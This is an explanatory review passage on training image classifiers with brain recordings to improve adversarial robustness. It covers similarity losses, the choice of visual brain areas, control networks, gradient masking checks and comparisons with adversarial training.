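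Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs Using a Deep CCA Neural Data Regularizer*, criticised an earlier similarity penalty based on monkey recordings. It forced every unit in a network layer to help reproduce the similarities found in only about 100 recorded neurons, which covered part of the visual field. It also gave noisy neurons as much influence as reliable ones. Li and colleagues had dealt with the noise problem by weighting each neuron by its signal-to-noise ratio, but their loss still cannot ignore features that the recorded neurons do not represent. A linear neural head can ignore them by giving them zero weight.

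### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also compares similarities, but it does so for a whole set of photographs at once. Let X be a table of network features and Y a table of brain responses, with one row per photograph and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two arrangements match apart from rotation and overall size, and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A training penalty can be 1 − CKA or any other quantity that falls as CKA rises.

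CKA is 0.71 in the four-photograph example, so stretching one direction lowers the score. Li and colleagues' loss normalises each photograph's features separately, whereas CKA normalises the whole table once, so photographs that produce unusually strong responses count for more in CKA. Li and colleagues note that the two losses behave much the same when the similarities are not close to −1 or 1.

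In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used CKA to align recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques with the corresponding late layer of CORnet-S, a network whose blocks are named after areas of the ventral stream. CORnet-S had already been trained to classify ImageNet, so the brain term changed features the network had already learned instead of guiding them from the start.

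A high similarity score does not by itself show that a network processes images as the brain does. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues adjust data directly to maximise scores such as CKA and linear regression. They say it is unclear what drives high scores and what score should count as good. When a network is trained to raise a score, a higher score shows only that the training worked, so robustness needs a separate test.

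### Deep canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a weighted sum of the network's features and a weighted sum of the brain responses that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

ρ = maximum over a, b of correlation(aᵀx, bᵀy)

It then looks for further pairs of weighted sums that add something new, up to a chosen number C. The deep version, DCCA, first passes each side through a small trainable network, so it can also find relationships that are not linear. The penalty is

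−(1/C) × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_C)

DCCA constrains the features least of the losses compared here. Stretching does not affect it, and both correlations in the four-photograph example are 1. Unlike a squared error, it can also ignore parts of the brain response. Pirlot and colleagues used C = 10, so the network and the recordings needed to share only ten dimensions. This helps when many neurons are noisy, but the trainable networks, each with three layers of 1,024 units, may be able to produce a correlation while the classifier's own features change very little.

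Pirlot and colleagues applied the penalty to the V1 layer of CORnet-Z, a simpler relative of CORnet-S, using recordings from monkey V1. They combined the two terms as

λ × DCCA penalty + (1 − λ) × cross-entropy

Dividing by C keeps the DCCA penalty on a similar scale however many pairs the researcher chooses, so λ is easier to compare between experiments than the α in a summed squared error.

Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, extended the method to three layers at once, matching the V1, V4 and IT blocks of CORnet-Z to recordings from the same areas in macaques. They gave each block its own λ and dropped the factor of 1 − λ from the cross-entropy term to make the values easier to set. Had they kept it, setting all three λ values to 0.9 would have multiplied the cross-entropy term by −1.7, and training would have rewarded wrong labels. An epoch, or one pass through the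 training images, took about 14 seconds without brain data, 49 seconds with one matched block and 77 seconds with three.

Jain and colleagues also replaced DCCA with two losses from self-supervised learning, which trains networks without labels. InfoNCE rewards the network when its features for a photograph are closer to the brain response to that photograph than to the responses to others in the batch. Like the penalty used by Shao and colleagues, VICReg contains a squared distance, but it adds two terms that keep the outputs varied and stop them from duplicating one another. Without these terms, the trainable networks that process the image features and the brain responses could reduce the distance to zero by giving the same output for every photograph. Shao and colleagues do not need the extra terms because their predictor is frozen and its targets stay varied throughout training.

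## Which brain areas have been used, and does the choice matter?

Shao and colleagues guided seven classifiers, each with responses from a different area of the human visual cortex, and attacked them all in the same way. Every guided classifier was more robust than the unguided one, and later areas generally helped more than V1 or V2. This ordering is the main evidence that the ventral stream builds up resistance in stages. However, the scanner recorded one area much more cleanly than the rest, and this and other differences between the areas could also affect the ordering.

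### The seven areas

| Area | Location | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| V1 (primary visual cortex) | Back of the head | Local details such as edges |
| V2 | Next to V1 | Local details, including combinations of edges |
| V4 | Further forward than V2 | Intermediate features, with some tolerance of changes to an object |
| VO (ventral occipital) | Underside of the brain, just in front of V4 | Objects |
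| PHC (posterior parahippocampal cortex) | Underside, further forward than VO | Scenes |
| LO (lateral occipital) | Side of the brain | Whole shapes |
| TO (temporal occipital) | Side, in front of LO | Motion and three-dimensional shape |

The seven areas split into two routes after V4, with VO and PHC on the underside of the brain and LO and TO on the side. If robustness builds up in stages, LO should help more than V4, and TO more than LO. This hypothesis does not clearly imply whether TO or PHC should help more, because neither comes after the other.

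TO is an unusual choice for a study of object recognition because it overlaps the human MT+ complex, a group of areas that respond strongly to movement, and the photographs shown in the scanner were still. Shao and colleagues included it because LO and TO together cover the back and front of the lateral occipital complex, a larger region that processes the shapes of objects. Other studies have also linked TO to the perception of three-dimensional shape. TO is not clearly a later stage than LO, because the corresponding motion area in monkeys receives direct connections from V1.

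Shao and colleagues located the areas in Subject 1 using a probabilistic atlas. Researchers make such an atlas by mapping the visual areas in many people, aligning the brains and counting how often each location falls in each area. The atlas can then assign a new brain's voxels to likely areas by position alone. This treats every area and every person the same way, but the borders are only approximate for any individual. V1 and V2 share a long border, so the atlas may have assigned some voxels to the wrong area, which would make the two targets more alike than the areas themselves are.

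### Fifty familiar categories

The classifiers learned to sort images into the 50 categories of ImageNet-50, which Shao and colleagues chose because they resemble the photographs people saw in the scanner. That choice favoured brain guidance, since the models that predict brain responses are likely to be less accurate on images of unfamiliar things.

ImageNet-50 is easier than the full ImageNet task. Random guessing is right 2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the full set of 1,000 categories, and an attacker has only 49 wrong labels to aim for instead of 999. Accuracies on ImageNet-50 are therefore not comparable with published accuracies on the full set. Comparisons between brain areas avoid this problem because every classifier learned the same 50 categories.

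### The four controls

In addition to the seven guided networks, Shao and colleagues trained four controls:

- The unguided network has only a task head and learns only from the labels. It shows how vulnerable a ResNet-18 is without any brain term.
- The random control has a neural head, but its targets come from an untrained predictor with random weights. If this network were as robust as the guided ones, the extra head and loss term would be enough to explain the gain.
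- The V1-shuffle control receives predictions from the properly trained V1 predictor, but for a different, randomly chosen photograph. If it were as robust as the V1-guided network, the gain could come from general statistical properties of the targets, with no need for information about the picture.
- The TO-shuffle control does the same with the TO predictor.

The four controls were about equally vulnerable to attack, and all the guided networks were less vulnerable. This makes it unlikely that just any added output layer or brain-like target would produce the gain.

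When Shao and colleagues compared how all the networks arranged the same photographs, the random control differed from the other controls. Its penalty had apparently changed the backbone's features without making the network more robust. The unguided and shuffled networks remained very similar to one another. This fits the concern that a shuffled penalty loses most of its effect during training, and it makes the shuffled controls less informative.

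The networks may also have started from different weights. Shao and colleagues describe the unguided network as "merely fine-tuned", which suggests that it began with weights from earlier training, but they do not say whether the other ten networks began with the same weights. If the others did not, comparing them with the unguided network would mix the effect of guidance with the effect of earlier training. The random and shuffled controls are safer comparisons because they share the guided networks' two-headed design.

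All four controls test whether brain guidance works at all. Comparing brain areas requires different controls, which would equalise recording quality and penalty strength.

### The ordering

Shao and colleagues attacked the networks with ℓ∞ PGD at a range of perturbation bounds. From least to most robust, the guided networks ranked as follows:

V1 ≈ V2 < V4 < LO < VO and PHC < TO

The ordering fits the hypothesis on both routes beyond V4. On the side of the brain, TO helped more than LO, and LO more than V4. On the underside, VO and PHC both helped more than V4. V2 was also expected to help more than V1, but it did not, and in some other tests the V2-guided network did slightly worse than the V1-guided one. Shao and colleagues suggest that this may reflect V2's role in separating regions of different texture.

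The broad pattern is unlikely to be due to luck. Seven areas can be ranked in 5,040 different orders, and only 48 of these put V1 and V2 in the bottom two places and V4 third from the bottom. If all orders were equally likely, a result like this would occur about 1% of the time. But the calculation doesn't identify the cause of the differences, which could lie in the recordings instead of the areas.

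*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, the retitled 2025 revision of the same work (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), compares two accounts of human robustness. One is that robustness develops progressively along the ventral stream, and the other is that it exists only in specialised later areas. Under the second account, guidance from V1 should not help at all. The V1-guided network did gain some robustness, and networks guided by later areas gained more, so the results favour the progressive account. A conference poster by Shao, Ma and colleagues, *Increasing robustness of ventral visual cortex revealed by neurally-guided deep neural networks*, reports that the pattern also held for other attacks, datasets and tasks.

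### Two ways to score robustness

The 2024 results use normalised accuracy:

normalised accuracy = 1 − |accuracy under attack − clean accuracy| / clean accuracy

An attack almost always lowers accuracy, and in that case the formula reduces to accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues chose it because they were interested in the change in robustness, not in how well each network classified ordinary images. The drawback is that a network can improve its score by doing worse on clean images. The following example is invented:

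| Perturbation bound | Network A, accuracy | Network A, normalised | Network B, accuracy | Network B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 1/255 | 60% | 75% | 54% | 77% |
| 2/255 | 40% | 50% | 37% | 53% |
| 3/255 | 20% | 25% | 19% | 27% |

Network A classifies more images correctly at every bound, but network B has higher normalised accuracy under every attack. At 2/255, for example, B's normalised accuracy is 37/70 (53%) and A's is 40/80 (50%).

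A modest loss of clean accuracy cannot reverse a large gain in normalised accuracy. Suppose an unguided network has a clean accuracy of 80% and a normalised accuracy of 50%, so it classifies 40% of attacked images correctly. A guided network with a normalised accuracy of 60% would still classify more attacked images correctly unless its clean accuracy fell below 67%. Small differences between brain areas are easier to reverse. If two networks had normalised accuracies of 60% and 58%, a difference of about three percentage points in clean accuracy could change which one classifies more attacked images correctly.

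In 2026, Shao and colleagues instead reported robust AUC, the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation bound. With accuracies a₁ to a₇ at seven evenly spaced bounds, the usual way to calculate it is

robust AUC = Δε × [(a₁ + a₂)/2 + (a₂ + a₃)/2 + … + (a₆ + a₇)/2]

where Δε is the gap between neighbouring bounds. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives an average accuracy. Between 1/255 and 3/255, the average is 40% for network A and about 37% for network B, so this score puts them in the right order. As Shao and colleagues describe it, robust AUC uses top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is correct, without dividing by clean accuracy.

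Two networks can have the same robust AUC even if one does better under weak attacks and the other under strong ones. The result also depends on the range of attack strengths tested. Shao and colleagues used bounds from 1/255 to 7/255, and at the strong end most networks may have little accuracy left to compare. They reported each guided network's robust AUC as a difference from the unguided network's, which shows the gain but not the starting level.

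### How accurate are the networks in absolute terms?

Shao and colleagues gave no clean accuracies in the text of the 2024 version, and they plotted only normalised accuracy under attack. A count from their 2026 work allows a rough estimate. To study the perturbations, they attacked the guided and control networks at a bound of 4/255 and kept every perturbation that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, about 1,945 per network on average.

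If the attack covered all 2,500 images in the ImageNet-50 validation set, the average network lost 78 percentage points of accuracy. Its clean accuracy must then have been at least 78%, and its accuracy under attack at most about 22%. If its clean accuracy was 85%, for example, about 7% would remain. The average includes the controls, so the best guided networks may have kept more of their accuracy.

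The count also varied between networks, by 179 images or about 7 percentage points. If that figure is a standard deviation, the largest and smallest losses must have differed by at least 13 points, because a standard deviation can be at most about half the range. The count does not show whether a network lost fewer correct answers because it resisted more attacks or because it had fewer correct answers to begin with.

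### Repeating the training and changing the person

Random starting weights can make a single training run misleading, so Shao and colleagues show results from five runs for each guided network and each control, in a graph adapted from their earlier work. Robust AUC rose systematically from early to late areas, with the largest gain from TO, and differed very little between runs. This score is not divided by clean accuracy, so the ordering does not seem to depend on the normalisation used in 2024.

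The five runs show that the result does not depend on a lucky set of starting weights. However, every run guided by TO used Subject 1's brain responses, so any peculiarity in those recordings would affect all five, and the result might not hold for another person.

Shao and colleagues' check on other people therefore matters more. They repeated the work with Subjects 2, 5 and 7, training new predictors for each. Later areas consistently gave larger gains than early ones, though the exact order of the areas varied from person to person. With four people, the broad pattern is unlikely to be due to one unusual brain, but the sample is too small to establish the order of LO, VO and PHC, especially since that order changes between people.

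### Signal quality as a rival explanation

Training on one brain area could produce a more robust classifier merely because the scanner measured that area better. Cleaner recordings give training targets that reflect more of the differences between photographs. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this problem for TO, which had both the highest noise ceiling and the most accurate predictor.

These are the noise ceilings for Subject 1, from the 2024 version:

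| Area | Mean noise ceiling | Standard deviation across voxels | Robustness of the guided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 31.1% | 24.0 points | Lowest, about equal to V2 |
| V2 | 29.9% | 23.9 points | Lowest, about equal to V1 |
| V4 | 31.8% | 18.8 points | Above V1 and V2 |
| LO | 29.3% | 15.0 points | Above V4 |
| VO | 31.6% | 15.6 points | Above LO |
| PHC | 30.0% | 17.2 points | Above LO |
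| TO | 43.0% | 20.4 points | Highest |

Apart from TO, the average ceilings lie within 2.5 percentage points of one another, and their order does not match the networks' order of robustness. LO has the lowest ceiling, yet its network was more robust than those guided by V1, V2 and V4. Differences in average signal quality therefore cannot easily explain why LO, VO and PHC did better than the early areas. TO's lead is much harder to interpret, because its ceiling is 11 points above the next highest.

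An average noise ceiling is also an incomplete measure of quality. It averages the ceilings of individual voxels, but an area with many noisy voxels can still provide a reliable overall pattern. A reliable signal may also be hard for a ResNet-18 to predict from the image. The predictor's accuracy on new photographs is closer to what matters for guidance, though it also depends on the recording.

Shao and colleagues compared robustness with signal quality for seven areas in each of the four people, which gave 28 pairs. They measured robustness as average accuracy at attack bounds of 0.007, 0.009 and 0.011, and plotted it separately against the mean noise ceiling and the predictor's accuracy. Robustness generally rose with signal quality. But networks guided by V1 and V2 were not more robust than those guided by later areas, even where the early areas had higher noise ceilings. V4 usually gave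 a moderate gain in robustness, whatever its noise ceiling.

Among the later areas, robustness followed data quality more closely. The four-person comparison therefore supports a difference between early and later areas but makes any ranking among the later areas less certain. TO may have come first because of what it represents, its cleaner signal, or both. The 28 points are also not fully independent, since seven come from each participant and a participant's restlessness or attentiveness would affect all seven.

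A direct test would add random noise to TO's recordings. Noise with 68% of the existing noise variance would lower a voxel's ceiling from 43% to 31%, the average in V1. Researchers could then train a new TO predictor on the noisier data and use it to guide a classifier. If that classifier still did better than those guided by VO and PHC, signal quality alone would not explain TO's lead. Shao and colleagues do not report such a test.

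### Other differences between the targets

If Shao and colleagues used the same α for every area, the penalty would have been stronger for areas with larger targets. A strong penalty from an area whose representation does not suit the task could reduce clean accuracy, and normalised accuracy would not show the drop. They could address this by reporting α, clean accuracy and the final size of the brain term for each area.

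The layer where guidance acts may also favour later areas. The penultimate layer averages over all positions, which suits later areas better than V1 because their responses depend less on an object's exact position. V1 might protect a classifier more if the guidance acted on an early layer, like the one usually selected during training to match mouse V1 in Li and colleagues' experiments. The ordering that Shao and colleagues found applies only to guidance at the penultimate layer.

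TO also resembles an ordinary classifier more than the early areas do. Shao and colleagues compared network features with recorded brain responses in 2026, and every type of network they tested, including unguided ones, matched TO better than it matched V1 or V4. They suggest that later areas group photographs more strongly by category, as a classifier learns to do. Guidance from TO may therefore conflict less with the labels than guidance from V1 does. If so, part of TO's advantage would come from being compatible with classification, and the areas might rank differently on a task that depends on fine detail or position.

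### Early responses and feedback

fMRI is too slow to separate an area's first response from later feedback, so a training target taken from V1 may contain information that V1 received from higher visual areas. Even perfect recordings therefore could not fully support the argument that robustness builds up in stages.

The most important evidence against the view that robustness exists only in later areas is that guidance from V1 helps. Shao and colleagues leave open whether it helps because of the features V1 extracts first or because of feedback that later improves V1's representation. If feedback is responsible, V1 guidance could work even though V1's first responses offer no protection.

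Feedback could also make the differences between areas look smaller than they are. If V1's recorded responses include a weak copy of information from later areas, a classifier guided by V1 can learn some of what a classifier guided by those areas learns. The protection gained from the first wave of signals, before feedback arrives, might then increase more steeply from V1 to later areas than the fMRI results suggest.

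## Does the gain hold under other attacks, and how large is it beside standard defences?

The ranking of brain areas comes mainly from one attack, PGD with an ℓ∞ bound, on one set of 50 categories. A network that resists one attack can still fail against another, so Shao and colleagues repeated the 2024 test with four more attacks, a second set of photographs and a second task. Guidance from later brain areas still protected networks more than guidance from early ones. However, the gain looks modest compared with that from adversarial training.

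### Four more attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the fast gradient method (FGM) each take a single step. FGSM works under an ℓ∞ bound and FGM, as used here, under an ℓ2 bound:

FGSM: x + ε × sign(∇L)

FGM: x + ε × ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If an image had two pixel values with gradients of 3 and −4, and ε were 1, FGSM would change the pixel values by 1 and −1, and FGM would change them by 0.6 and −0.8.

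DeepFool looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label. It pretends that the network's scores change linearly around the image, which gives a distance to the boundary with each wrong category k:

distance = (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂

where z_y is the score of the correct category. Suppose the correct category scores 5, "cat" scores 4 and "bus" scores 3. If the gradient difference has a length of 1 for "cat" and 4 for "bus", the distances are 1 and 0.5, so "bus" is the easier target despite its lower score. DeepFool steps to the nearest boundary, recalculates and repeats until the label changes.

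AutoAttack runs several attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them. Shao and colleagues list four components:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, as DeepFool does, but keeps pulling the search back towards the original image.
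- Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that raise the loss. It needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients.

The guided networks ranked in much the same order under all four attacks as under PGD, although their accuracies differed. FGSM and FGM add little to the evidence, because a network that withstands a single-step attack may still fail against one with many steps. AutoAttack is a harder test, and the two ℓ2 attacks test robustness to a different kind of perturbation.

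The ℓ2 results matter because protection against one norm may not carry over to another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on an automated testing tool, reports that the worst-case gap across norms averaged 23.5 percentage points for ten hardened CIFAR-10 networks. Unlike adversarial training, brain guidance does not specify a set of allowed perturbations, so it is not designed to favour protection against ℓ∞ attacks over ℓ2 attacks.

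The strength of the AutoAttack test depends on which version Shao and colleagues ran. Their 2024 paper names APGD-DLR, which usually means an untargeted attack that accepts any wrong label. The slides for a workshop talk, *Neural-guidance by the Human Ventral Visual Stream Improves Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), instead list APGD-T, which aims at particular wrong labels. According to *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity), the targeted variants are very effective but take a lot of computation, while the untargeted ones are fast but less effective. If the published results came from the untargeted version, they may overstate every network's accuracy under attack.

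### Smaller photographs and a different task

Shao and colleagues also trained guided networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and attacked the networks with ℓ∞ PGD. Guidance from later brain areas still helped more than guidance from early ones, but the gain was smaller, and the curves were so close together that the researchers enlarged part of the graph to separate them.

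They suggest that the effect may be weaker because the small images have different statistics. The predictors also had to work from shrunken photographs, and nobody had chosen the categories to suit the brain data, whereas Shao and colleagues had done so for ImageNet-50. Guidance may therefore work less well when the training images differ from those the person saw in the scanner, which would limit its use for images such as X-rays or satellite pictures.

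The second task was writing captions. If guidance improves a network's features, the benefit should remain when a different system uses them. Shao and colleagues removed both heads from each network trained on ImageNet-50, froze the backbone and trained a decoder, a second network, to write captions from the backbone's features one word at a time. They also removed the average pooling step, so the decoder received a grid of features that preserved where things were in the picture.

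They scored the captions with BLEU-1, which measures the share of a caption's words that also appear in captions written by people. Suppose the network writes "a dog runs on grass" and a person wrote "a dog is running across the grass". Three of the network's five words match, a share of 0.6. Because the caption is shorter than the seven-word reference, BLEU-1 multiplies this share by a penalty of exp(1 − 7/5), or 0.67, to give a score of 0.40.

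PGD attacks on the captioning system produced the same ranking of brain areas. That system no longer had the task head, so the protection must lie at least partly in the backbone.

The captioning test has two weaknesses. BLEU-1 ignores word order, so "a horse chases a dog" gets full marks when the reference is "a dog chases a horse". The test also used photographs that Subject 1 had seen in the scanner, split into training and test sets as they were for the neural predictors. The task was therefore new, but the pictures were of the kind for which the brain predictions were most reliable.

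### Could guidance merely hide the gradients?

Some defences make attacks fail without making the network more robust. This is called gradient masking. Damaging perturbations still exist within the bound, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradients. Rounding the pixel values can mask gradients, for example, because a small change then has either no effect or a sudden one.

An ordinary-looking network can also mask its gradients. If a classifier gives three categories scores of 10, 6 and 2, the softmax function gives the first category a probability of 0.982, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that score is −0.018. Multiplying all the weights and constants in the final layer by 100 changes the scores to 1,000, 600 and 200. Every image keeps its label, so the network is as easy to fool as before. But the first category's probability is now so close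 to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and stays at its starting point.

The difference of logits ratio gets round this problem:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

For scores of 10, 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or −0.5. It is also −0.5 for scores of 1,000, 600 and 200, so an attack that uses this loss still has a useful gradient after the scores have grown.

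The brain-guided classifier tested is a standard ResNet-18 with no obvious source of gradient masking, such as rounding or random noise. Training could still have changed the scale of its scores or the shape of its loss in a way that makes PGD miss adversarial examples, so this needs testing.

AutoAttack can test for gradient masking because it includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Reznik and colleagues note that masking cannot affect their own gradient-free search either. If guidance had only masked the gradients, Square Attack should have found many of the perturbations that PGD missed, bringing the guided networks' accuracy closer to that of the controls. The networks ranked the same under AutoAttack, so masking is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

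Robustness to Square Attack does not rule out partial gradient masking. The attack searches by trial and error with a limited number of tries, so it can miss perturbations that an accurate gradient would reveal. A guided network that was partly masked and partly robust could therefore appear more robust than it is.

Shao and colleagues discuss the ranking under AutoAttack but not how far accuracy drops from PGD to AutoAttack, which would be more informative. In the four hardened ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues used, accuracy was only 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD. A much larger drop in the guided networks would mean that PGD had missed perturbations that fool them.

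Automated checks for gradient masking also exist. The one in *Auto-ART* measures how completely a gradient attack has converged, and it flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between 64% and 100%. Shao and colleagues report no such check.

The guided networks' loss changed more slowly around each image, as measured by the size of the loss gradient. This does not establish that the networks are robust either, because gradient masking can also make the gradient small.

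### Adversarial images made on another network

A transfer attack gives further evidence because it takes its gradients from a different network, which avoids any gradient masking in the target. Shao and colleagues used PGD to make adversarial images on the unguided network, then tested the other networks on them. The guided networks kept more of their clean accuracy than the controls, and those guided by later brain areas kept the most.

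These images fooled the guided networks less often than the controls. If guidance had worked only by masking gradients, the rates should have been about the same, so the result is evidence against masking alone. However, adversarial images transfer best between networks that have learned similar features, and the guided networks represented photographs differently from the unguided one. The guided networks could have just as many weaknesses in different places, which attacks designed for them could still exploit.

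The random control's features also differed from those of the unguided network, yet it was more susceptible to the transferred images than the guided networks were. Having different features was therefore not enough by itself to produce the guided networks' level of resistance. But the guided networks' features may have differed more, or in ways that mattered more for transfer.

Shao and colleagues also compared guidance with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that discourages large responses to small changes in the image. They trained five unguided ResNet-18s with different amounts of weight decay, chosen so that the loss changed about as slowly around each image as in the guided networks. Stronger weight decay made the networks more resistant to PGD.

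Guided networks kept more accuracy than weight-decay networks of similar smoothness when tested on adversarial images made on an unguided network. This held at all four neighbourhood sizes used to measure smoothness, so guidance seems to do something that a general smoothing penalty does not. But the comparison is biased towards guidance, because the weight-decay networks' features closely resembled those of the unguided network. Attacks made on a weight-decay network, or on a classifier guided by a different brain area, would have been a fairer test.

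Comparing white-box and transfer attacks on the same network would test for masking more directly. A white-box attack should lower accuracy more than a transfer attack, as it did for the hardened network of Mądry and colleagues. If transferred images fooled a guided network more often than PGD aimed at its own weights, PGD would be following misleading gradients. Shao and colleagues used the transfer results to compare how networks represent images and did not make this check.

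### What did the attacker know?

In the white-box tests, the attacker had every weight that affects the label. Shao and colleagues had removed the neural head, but this did not fundamentally weaken the attacks because the head plays no part in choosing the label. An attacker with perfect gradients and unlimited time would not need to know that the classifier had been trained with brain data.

Real attacks are imperfect searches, and knowledge of the brain objective could help them. An attacker who had the neural head could look for the perturbation τ that solves

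maximise L(f(x + τ), y) + β × ‖fⁿ(fˢ(x + τ)) − fⁿ(fˢ(x))‖²

The added term, with weight β, rewards perturbations that change the predicted brain response. If the classification loss were flat around an image, this term could move the search to a region where the classification loss is useful again. It might also do more harm to the features that guidance had shaped. The 2024 experiments did not include an attack designed around the defence in this way.

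In the transfer test, the attacker had even less knowledge, since the adversarial images came from a network trained without brain data. But the brain recordings and code are public, so an attacker who knew about the defence could train their own guided classifier and build adversarial images on that. These might transfer much better, because the two networks would share an architecture, a training method and a set of brain targets.

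### Guidance beside adversarial training

The largest gain Shao and colleagues report is a "22% accuracy increase" under PGD, in the workshop slides. This figure probably refers to accuracy as a share of each network's clean accuracy, because the slides have a separate page for results without normalisation. It comes from the best network at the most favourable attack strength.

Current adversarially trained networks set a much higher standard. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks hardened networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Reznik and colleagues took two leading ImageNet networks from it, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, and two more from another collection. The results below are for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a bound of 4/255:

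| Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under PGD, 100 steps | Clean accuracy | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 63.9% | 79.7% | 196.5 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 61.7% | 78.8% | 197.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 52.2% | 74.7% | 86.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 71.0% | 44.5 |

A rough comparison is possible at the same bound. If Shao and colleagues (2026) attacked the whole validation set, the number of predictions they overturned means that the seven guided networks and four controls averaged at most about 22% accuracy under attack. This limit assumes that the networks classified every clean image correctly. The guided networks alone would then have averaged at most 35%, and only if the controls got every attacked image wrong. With a more realistic clean accuracy of 90%, the guided average would be at most 19%.

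The adversarially trained ResNet-101 was 46.5% accurate under PGD, which is 65% of its clean accuracy. Both figures are considerably higher than the most generous estimates for the average guided network. The best guided network may have done better than the average, but there is little reason to think, based on these estimates, that guidance comes close to adversarial training at this perturbation bound.

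A precise comparison is impossible because the tests differ in several ways, and the differences do not all point in the same direction:

- **Categories.** The guided networks chose among 50 labels and the hardened ones among 1,000. With fewer wrong labels nearby, an attack has less to work with, which favours the guided networks.
- **Network size.** ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, a quarter as many as ResNet-101. Larger networks tend to gain more from adversarial training, so this favours the hardened ones.
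- **Training data.** ImageNet-50 has about 64,000 training photographs, compared with about 1.28 million in the full set. This also favours the hardened networks.
- **Attack.** Leaderboard scores come from AutoAttack, while most of the guided results come from PGD, which can only give the same accuracy or a higher one if AutoAttack includes an equally strong PGD search. This favours the guided networks.

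The 2024 experiments compared guidance with ordinary training, uninformative brain targets and weight decay, none of which is a strong defence. They did not include a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on the same 50 categories and attacked with the same settings, which would be the direct test of how guidance compares with a standard defence.

### What each defence costs

Guidance takes less compute than adversarial training. Its extra forward pass adds about a third to the compute of an ordinary training step. The hardened networks in the table were trained with three PGD steps per image, which roughly quadruples the compute because each step needs a forward and a backward pass.

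Training length adds to the difference. Three of the four networks Reznik and colleagues used had 300 epochs of adversarial training, which takes about as much computation as 1,200 ordinary epochs.

Researchers need to train the predictor only once and can then reuse it for any number of classifiers. It trains on 8,859 photographs, about 14% as many as the classifier, so with the same number of epochs and the same image size it would add roughly 14% to the compute needed for ordinary training.

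The brain recordings are the expensive part. Subject 1's data alone came from about 27,750 usable trials in a 7-tesla scanner. Recordings for everyday photographs are already public, but a company that wanted to protect a classifier for medical scans could not rely on them in the same way, and might need to scan people while they view thousands of medical images. Adversarial training needs only the labelled images that the company already has.

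### Using both together

Guidance might be more useful as an addition to adversarial training than as a replacement, since the two methods place different demands on the network. Adversarial training requires the label to stay the same when the image changes slightly, while guidance requires the features to reflect how a brain area distinguishes one clean photograph from another. Shao and colleagues did not combine the two in their 2024 experiments, so their results cannot show whether guidance would make an already robust network more robust.

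One way to combine them would be to train on attacked images but keep the brain targets from the clean ones:

minimise the average of [ ℓ(fᵗ(fˢ(x + τ)), y) + α × ‖fⁿ(fˢ(x + τ)) − g(x)‖² ]

where τ is the perturbation that PGD finds for each image. The classifier would have to predict the same brain response before and after the attack, which ordinary guidance never asks of it. The frozen predictor would receive only the clean image, so its own fragility would not corrupt the targets.

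With three PGD steps, the predictor's forward pass would add only about 8% to the compute for a training step. The experiment would need four versions of the same network: one trained normally, one with guidance, one with adversarial training and one with both. If the network trained with both were no more robust than the one with adversarial training alone, the brain data would be duplicating protection that adversarial training already provides. If it were more robust, guidance could be worth using despite its modest gain on its own.

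## Does it protect against semantic attacks?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of this. Shao and colleagues used only attacks that make small numerical changes to an image. A semantic attack changes something a person can plainly see, such as colour, pose or texture, without changing what the object is. The closest evidence is from an experiment that tested whether guided networks recognise objects by shape or surface texture. The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not involve an attack.

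### Large changes to the same object

In a semantic attack, the attacker chooses the settings of a visible transformation instead of a separate change for every pixel:

maximise over s in S: L(f(T(x, s)), y)

Here T is the transformation, s stands for its settings, and S is the range of settings for which a person would still name the same object.

| Attack | What the attacker sets | What changes in the picture |
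|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | An angle on the colour wheel | Colours, while outlines stay in place |
| Rotation | An angle in the plane of the picture | The position and tilt of every part |
| New viewpoint | The camera's position around the object | Which parts are visible, and the outline |
| Generative edit | The numbers from which an image generator builds the picture | Anything the generator can vary, such as lighting, fur or background |

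Robustness within a perturbation bound is almost no evidence of robustness to semantic attacks, because these attacks can change pixels by much more than the bound allows. For example, shifting the hue of a red pixel with RGB values of 200, 40 and 40 by 30° makes it orange, with values of 200, 120 and 40. This raises the green value by 80 brightness steps, more than 11 times the largest bound in the 2026 experiments, which was 7 steps (7/255). For this pixel, a hue shift of less than 3° is enough to exceed that bound.

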